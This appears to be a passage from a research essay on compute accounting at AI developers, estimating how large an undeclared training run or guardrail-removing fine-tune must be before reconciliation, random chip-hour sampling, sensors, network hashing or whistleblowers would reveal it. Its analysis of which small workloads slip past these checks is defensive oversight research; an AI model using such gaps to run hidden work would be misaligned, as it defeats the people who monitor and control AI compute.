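No comparable estimate exists yet for the end of 2026, so the last row of the next table is a projection. The forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* includes a forecast of 3–4 gigawatts for a leading developer's own compute by then, compared with OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. If all the new capacity were GB200s, which deliver about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 3.1 to 4.3 million H100s. The fleet could be larger still, because OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on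 compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

| End of year | Fleet, H100-equivalents | Monthly threshold if sigma is 1% | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 2.5 million chip-hours | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 9.3 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 41.9 million | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2026 (projected) | 3.1–4.3 million | 74–103 million | 1.1–1.5 × 10^26 |

In 2023, accounts with a 1% error would have revealed an undeclared run the size of DeepSeek-V3. By the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed an error (sigma) of 0.06% to detect a run of that size. The smallest detectable run exceeds 10^26 FLOP once the fleet reaches 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which on this projection has already happened. With a fleet larger than that, someone could train a typical 2026 Claude model in a single month, and the compute total would not reliably reveal it.

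If the largest training runs keep growing as fast as developers' fleets, each will take up about the same share of a fleet as before, and a reconciliation with a fixed percentage error will reveal them just as well. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than OpenAI's fleet grew in 2024 and 2025. But runs that reach a fixed level of danger will become harder to notice, because the compute needed for a given ability tends to fall. In 2026, Anthropic pushed the frontier with models that used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of what Grok 4 had used the year before.

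Growth may slow somewhat, because no developer can outgrow the supply of chips for ever. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was already about 13% of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had sold by then. Even growth of 2.5-fold a year would raise the 2025 threshold from 42 million chip-hours to 262 million in two years.

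Keeping separate accounts for each pool largely avoids this problem. If a developer grows by adding pools of 1,000 chips, each pool's accounts stay almost as sensitive as before. With 4,300 pools instead of 1,740, the auditor would have to raise the limits slightly to avoid extra false alarms, and the smallest job that could be reliably detected in a pool would rise from 41,400 to 42,900 chip-hours. With the same growth, the threshold for the fleet total would rise from 42 million to 103 million chip-hours.

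### Insiders

An insider would need tens of millions of chip-hours to train a frontier model from scratch, perhaps one meant from the start to serve a small group. With a sigma of 1%, OpenAI's accounts for late 2025 might well reveal this, especially if the training was done within a month or two. Accounts from a year later would be less likely to reveal it unless they had improved.

But an insider at an AI company seldom needs to train a new model, because the company already has some of the best in the world. Modifying an existing model takes far less compute. DeepSeek used about a nineteenth as many chip-hours to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3, and this greatly changed what the model could do. That work is 284 times smaller than the fleet's 1% threshold. The small fine-tune, which might be enough to remove a model's guardrails, is about 240,000 times smaller than the threshold.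 No plausible improvement in fleet-level accounting would reveal a workload that small.

Running an existing model is no easier to see in the developer's total compute use, because a copy that occupies 16 chips all month uses fewer than 12,000 chip-hours.

Separate accounts for the servers that hold unreleased models would reveal smaller workloads. If those servers had 1,000 chips in total, accounts with a 1% error would reveal a workload about the size of R1's training, but the fine-tune would still be about 140 times too small to detect.

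## What evidence can reveal workloads that budget totals miss?

To notice a job as small as the fine-tune, an auditor needs evidence about individual jobs, the files they leave behind and the people who run them. Past cases of unauthorised computing give some idea of which evidence exposes it.

### How small unauthorised uses came to light

Several documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do vast numbers of calculations to earn digital coins. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, dealt with one in 2014. Its Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) says that a researcher used more than $150,000 of computing on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000–10,000. The researcher claimed to be running tests, but neither university had authorised any. The inspectors write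 that they "received reports" of the mining, but don't say where the reports came from or how long the mining lasted.

Three employees of a nuclear research institute in Sarov, Russia, began mining cryptocurrency on unused work computers in May 2017, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies at work* (2019). Their arrest became public in February 2018, so the mining lasted about nine months at most. The estimated damage was just over a million roubles, or about $15,600. How they were caught is less clear. Gizmodo, relying on Russian media, reported that they had tried to use the institute's supercomputer, which was normally offline, and were caught when they tried to connect it to the internet. Meduza's account of the court case doesn't mention a supercomputer.

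The third case was at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), the contractor mined about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency and cost CSIRO at least A$76,000 in lost supercomputing. CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police, who searched the contractor's home in March. Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* dates the mining to January and February, so it lasted two months at most.

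At $2 per chip-hour, the $150,000 in the NSF case would now rent 75,000 H100-hours. If someone used that many hours in one month, accounts with a 1% error would almost certainly reveal the use in a 1,000-chip pool, but not in a fleet the size of OpenAI's.

Miners are probably easier to catch than an insider who misuses a model. A miner's earnings rise with the chip-hours used, and the NSF researcher earned at most seven cents for each dollar of computing, so mining is worthwhile only on a large scale. An insider with an unreleased model might need only a few hundred chip-hours to get what they want. CSIRO noticed its contractor's mining because system performance dropped, but a job that small would barely affect performance.

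### What exposes workplace fraud

Fraud investigators have far more data. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers frauds that people committed against their own employers, with 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| What first exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration before detection |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
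| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Reconciliation exposed few frauds, but it exposed them earlier than tips or audits did. It still took eight months, and in that time a copy of a model running on 16 chips would use about 93,000 chip-hours, nearly two-thirds of what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1.

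Employees supplied 55% of the fraud tips, and customers and suppliers supplied another 32%. Customers and suppliers presumably often noticed because the fraud affected their own orders or bills. Few outsiders would notice an AI developer's employee misusing some chips, so tips may expose a smaller share of undeclared computing than of fraud.

All these percentages cover only discovered frauds. Suppose employees commit 1,000 frauds and investigators learn of 200, 86 of them through tips. Tips would then account for 43% of known frauds but would have exposed less than 9% of all frauds. The mining cases have the same gap, since the police statements cover only miners who were caught. These figures therefore provide no basis for estimating how often undeclared computing happens or how likely a given check is to find it.

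### Drawing chip-hours at random

An auditor can examine a sample of the work without waiting for a tip. Financial auditors often treat each dollar in an account as a separate unit, draw some at random and examine the invoice each belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one, so the method concentrates on large items without ignoring small ones.

The same method works for chip-hours. An auditor draws a chip and an hour at random, finds out what the chip was doing, and checks whether an approved use explains it. If a share *p* of all chip-hours is undeclared, the chance that *n* draws miss every one of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, that must be no more than 5%:

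n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small

If 0.1% of chip-hours are undeclared, the auditor needs about 3,000 draws. On average, three of them will land on undeclared chip-hours, but by chance none might.

Drawing an undeclared chip-hour helps only if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers recognise only half of the undeclared chip-hours drawn, the effective share falls to 0.05% and the auditor needs about 6,000 draws. The table applies both assumptions to one month of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

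| Undeclared workload | Share of the month's chip-hours | Draws if reviewers recognise all | Draws if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4% | 120 | 250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22% | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| 1.27 million chip-hours | 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 0.012% | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| Small fine-tune | 0.00001% | 22 million | 45 million |

Checking individual draws is much better than comparing totals for finding medium-sized workloads. A fleet total with a 1% error would usually miss a run like DeepSeek-V3, whereas 2,700 draws would find it 95% of the time, even with fairly poor reviewers. The variation that obscures a total matters much less when reviewers check each draw separately.

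Drawing only from the servers that hold unreleased models would reduce the number of draws needed, but finding the small fine-tune would still be impractical. If those servers had 1,000 chips and the auditor always recognized the workload when a draw included it, the auditor would need 14 draws to find a workload like R1's training and about 12,800 to find the fine-tune.

The calculation for imperfect reviewers also assumes that each draw gives them an independent chance of detecting an undeclared job. This is optimistic, because a label plausible enough to fool one reviewer may fool every reviewer who draws that job. In that case, 60,000 draws would do no better than 6,000, and better evidence about each job would help more than a larger sample.

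### Where to draw from

The auditor should sample from metered capacity instead of the scheduler log. A sample of logged jobs can reveal misdeclared work, but it can't include work that isn't in the log. Sampling from capacity covers both kinds of work, as well as hours that the developer recorded as idle.

Sampling also turns up many unexplained draws that have innocent causes. In the imaginary 3,000-chip pool, the residual was 3,000 of 300,000 chip-hours, or 1%, so about 30 of 3,000 draws would have no explanation in the records. If an undeclared job made up 300 chip-hours of that residual, it would account for about three of the 30, and the rest might be debugging programs or late repair tickets. Unlike the residual total, each unexplained draw gives the reviewer a specific question to ask, such as who was using a certain server at 3 a.m. on Saturday.

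At 15 minutes per draw, 3,000 draws would take 750 hours, or a month's work for nearly five people. Software could do much of this. A long training run on a large share of the fleet would appear in hundreds of the draws, and a program could confirm that each chip drawn belonged to that run.

### Matching a job to its code, approval and results

Besides its entry in the scheduler log, a job has a code version and a project approval, and it probably saved a model or some results. A reviewer can check whether these are consistent. For one of the long-document team's experiments, the code should train on long documents, the approved list should include the experiment, and the saved model should be one that this code could have produced. If a team member had recorded private work as another of the team's experiments, the label might look right, but the code or the saved model probably wouldn't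 match it.

Paperwork can be false, so a reviewer may want to repeat some of the work. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest picking two neighbouring checkpoints at random and rerunning the training from the earlier one to see whether it produces the later one. For inference, the reviewer would rerun the model on a random sample of its prompts. If a 2,000 chip-hour experiment had saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between two neighbouring ones would take about 100 chip-hours, or 5% of the original. That is too much computation to repeat for every job but reasonable for a few doubtful ones.

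Even an honestly reported workload may not give identical results when it is rerun, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time and the small rounding differences build up. Baker and colleagues think that a developer could remove this variation from inference with little overhead, and that reviewers could allow for it statistically in training, though researchers have run only limited tests of the methods for training. Inference has since become easier to check. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference programs already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. They add that DeepSeek published software in 2026 that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, reportedly with little loss of speed.

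Reviewers must check the size of a declared job as well as its purpose, because overstating the compute a job needed can hide other work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate declarations and having an AI model inspect the code. A developer could also store programs securely and apply better tests to them later, which might deter someone who expects to escape today's tests.

Some jobs, such as a researcher's conversation with an unreleased model, may leave little to match beyond a list of prompts. A developer can partly fill this gap by recording which jobs open a model's files. The small fine-tune used only 171 chip-hours, but it has to load the unreleased model, so a complete list of jobs that loaded the model would include it. If 400 jobs loaded the model in a month, a small team could review every one, which is much less work than 12,800 random draws. The list is useful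 only if people can't reach the model in any other way, so the developer also has to restrict where copies are kept.

### What physical sensors can add

A reviewer who can't trust the log or the files may have to rely on physical measurements. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use sensors, such as power meters, in compute accounting. In each, the inspector starts with declared work that has already been verified and calculates how much of the measured chip use that work explains. The last column of the table shows the methods applied to the long-document team's 16,000 chip-hours of honest, finished work, with invented errors.

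| Method | What the inspector measures | How declared work explains it | Main source of error | Example of a false discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak speed × assumed utilisation) | The utilisation that the job really achieved | 3,200 chip-hours, if the inspector assumes 50% and the job reached 40% |
| Estimated hardware operations | Power use, converted into operations | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated ones | The energy used per operation, and the number of repeated operations | About 1,500, if the chips did 10% more operations than the model needed and the inspector allowed for none |
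| Physical signatures | Active chip-hours and their pattern of power use or data traffic | Chip-hours whose pattern fits a verified job | How well the inspector can predict a job's pattern | 480, if 3% of the hours have an unexpected pattern |

An inspector using the first method needs to know the highest utilisation a job could reach. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating it from similar jobs or from a theoretical model of the chips, but they expect that significant uncertainty may remain. Overestimating it causes false alarms, while underestimating it lets the developer attribute more chip-hours to its declared work than that work used, and an undeclared job could fit into the difference.

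An inspector who converts power into operations doesn't have to guess the utilisation, but several kinds of job may fit the same power reading, each with a different number of operations. This method suits inference better than training because inference doesn't normally repeat calculations, so the inspector doesn't have to allow for repeats.

A physical signature is the pattern a job produces over time. Training, for instance, tends to alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so its power use rises and falls. The inspector can learn what pattern to expect by running the same job on similar hardware that both sides trust, or by modelling it. Baker and colleagues leave open how easily one job could imitate another's pattern. They also suggest using signatures to support the first method, because a new technique that raised utilisation above the assumed figure might also change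 the pattern.

None of these methods has a published error rate for a whole data centre, so nobody can yet calculate the smallest workload they would reveal. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the sensors until research substantially improves both the equipment and the analysis.

A company checking its own staff could use signatures sooner, because it can take readings from the chips' monitoring software. A job labeled "training" should be reviewed if its chips never exchange results. This check can help identify misdeclared work, which the residual can't reveal.

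### Bills and network records

Two proposals from 2026 would create records outside the cluster. The audits of cloud providers that Avellar and Grunewald propose are closer to ready because they rely on records that providers already have, and they could begin within about a year. Providers would report each large customer's compute twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald consider this relatively invasive and acknowledge that a sophisticated customer could evade it.

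The main limitation for catching insiders is that a cloud provider bills the whole developer as one customer, so the bill doesn't distinguish one employee's jobs from another's. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

Cankaya and colleagues would instead record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Their device would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data, for everything that passed through it. The auditor would keep the hashes and the developer would keep the data. The auditor could later pick a hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether declared work explained it. The auditor would never read the data directly.

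This approach could help reveal small workloads because an insider usually needs to get the results out of the cluster, however few chip-hours the job used. But an auditor can't spot anything suspicious from the hashes alone. If the misuse produces a page of text, the auditor still has to pick that page to request from an enormous number of others.

The device also can't detect the hidden computation itself, and it is useful only if other security measures rule out any unmonitored connection. Cankaya and colleagues regard information hidden in a model's ordinary outputs as the largest remaining weakness. So far they have a design and a slow software simulation. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much to build as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack it.

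### Would this slow researchers down or invade their privacy?

Sampling needn't bring back the delays that loose budgets avoid, because it happens after a job has run and nobody waits for permission. Suppose a developer samples 3,000 chip-hours a month and software explains 90% of them. If each of the other 300 takes ten minutes of a researcher's time, researchers across the company would spend a total of 50 hours a month on them. Even if reviewers repeated 100 chip-hours of training for each of the 300, they would use 30,000 chip-hours, or about 0.002% of OpenAI's monthly capacity at the end of 2025.

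Controls on access to unreleased models could cause more delay, particularly if a second person has to approve each use. The developer would have to accept some of that delay, but it can limit the rule to the models that warrant it.

Privacy is harder to protect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, examine ways for chips to report how developers use them. They warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and that companies may worry about trade secrets, so they want rules on who can see the information and how it can be used. Employees have similar worries about their employer, because a list of a researcher's prompts could reveal an illness, a job application or a draft complaint about management.

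Baker and colleagues would protect privacy partly by checking only very large uses of compute, which would leave out an insider's small jobs. A developer could instead base reviewers' access on the model being used. For ordinary work, reviewers would see a job's owner, purpose and code version. For unreleased models with dangerous abilities, they could also see prompts, preferably only the few that software had flagged as not fitting the job's stated purpose.

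People who work on those models would still lose some privacy. That seems fair when they have access to a system that could do serious harm, as long as the company tells them beforehand and doesn't use the records to judge their performance.

### When the suspect is in charge

All these checks are weaker against someone who can approve a project, change the log and tell the reviewers to stop. ACFE's figures suggest how much difference seniority makes. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that owners and executives made up 16% of the perpetrators. Senior people's access to more money may explain much of the difference in cost, but it doesn't obviously explain why their frauds lasted almost three times as long.

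The usual defence in bookkeeping is separation of duties, which means that no one person handles every stage of a transaction. The employee who pays suppliers, for example, shouldn't also reconcile the bank account. A developer could divide the work on compute like this:

| Duty | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Approve projects and their budgets | Research director |
| Assign chips and grant access to models | Cluster staff |
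| Keep the logs and meter readings | Security or finance department |
| Draw samples and investigate discrepancies | Internal auditors who report to the board |

A research director who wanted to run an undeclared job would then need help from the cluster staff and would leave a record that neither the director nor the staff could edit. This arrangement is less effective against a chief executive, to whom most of these people report. In 7% of ACFE's cases, somebody had forced or altered an account reconciliation, so the reconciliation also needs protection from tampering.

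One remedy is to keep some records where no executive can reach them. A cloud provider could send its bill directly to a committee of the board. The cluster could send a copy of the scheduler log to an outside auditor every hour, so any later change to the company's version would create a mismatch. This would reveal entries that were altered later, but not entries that were false from the start.

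More ambitiously, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could observe the chip's data traffic and sign statements about its work. If someone interfered with the case, the device would erase the secret key needed for signing, so the data centre's operator couldn't forge a statement even with full control of the software. According to the paper, several technical problems remain unsolved, and early versions may have to compromise on security.

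Oversight can also create a powerful new insider. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and they recommend caution with systems that can both monitor chips and enforce rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Inside a developer, the reviewers could be allowed to see every record but required to get someone else's approval before stopping a job.

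### People who notice

Executives rarely do everything themselves, so other employees may know about a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use because they don't depend on new technology. A large AI project tends to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation on that scale.

An employee can also help without suspecting anyone. An engineer may know only that a server hall was busy last weekend. If the developer declared the hall idle, the engineer could point out the contradiction when an auditor showed them the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees check the declarations that relate to their own work. Auditors could meet every relevant employee privately for the same length of time, so that a meeting wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. To protect trade secrets, the company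 and the auditors could agree in advance on what employees may disclose.

Rewards might encourage more people to come forward. Baker and colleagues cite the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helps to bring in. It awarded about $600 million in 2023. A company could offer similar rewards for reports of unexplained compute, but it would have to protect people who made an honest mistake.

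There is some evidence that a formal reporting channel helps. In ACFE's data, frauds at organisations with a channel lasted a median of 11 months and cost a median of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that set one up probably have better controls in other ways.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. An undeclared training run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from the cluster staff. A fine-tune on eight chips might involve only one person, and AI agents could reduce the number of people needed for larger jobs. If an employee ran a small workload alone and no colleague saw it, the developer would have to rely on its record of who opened the model.
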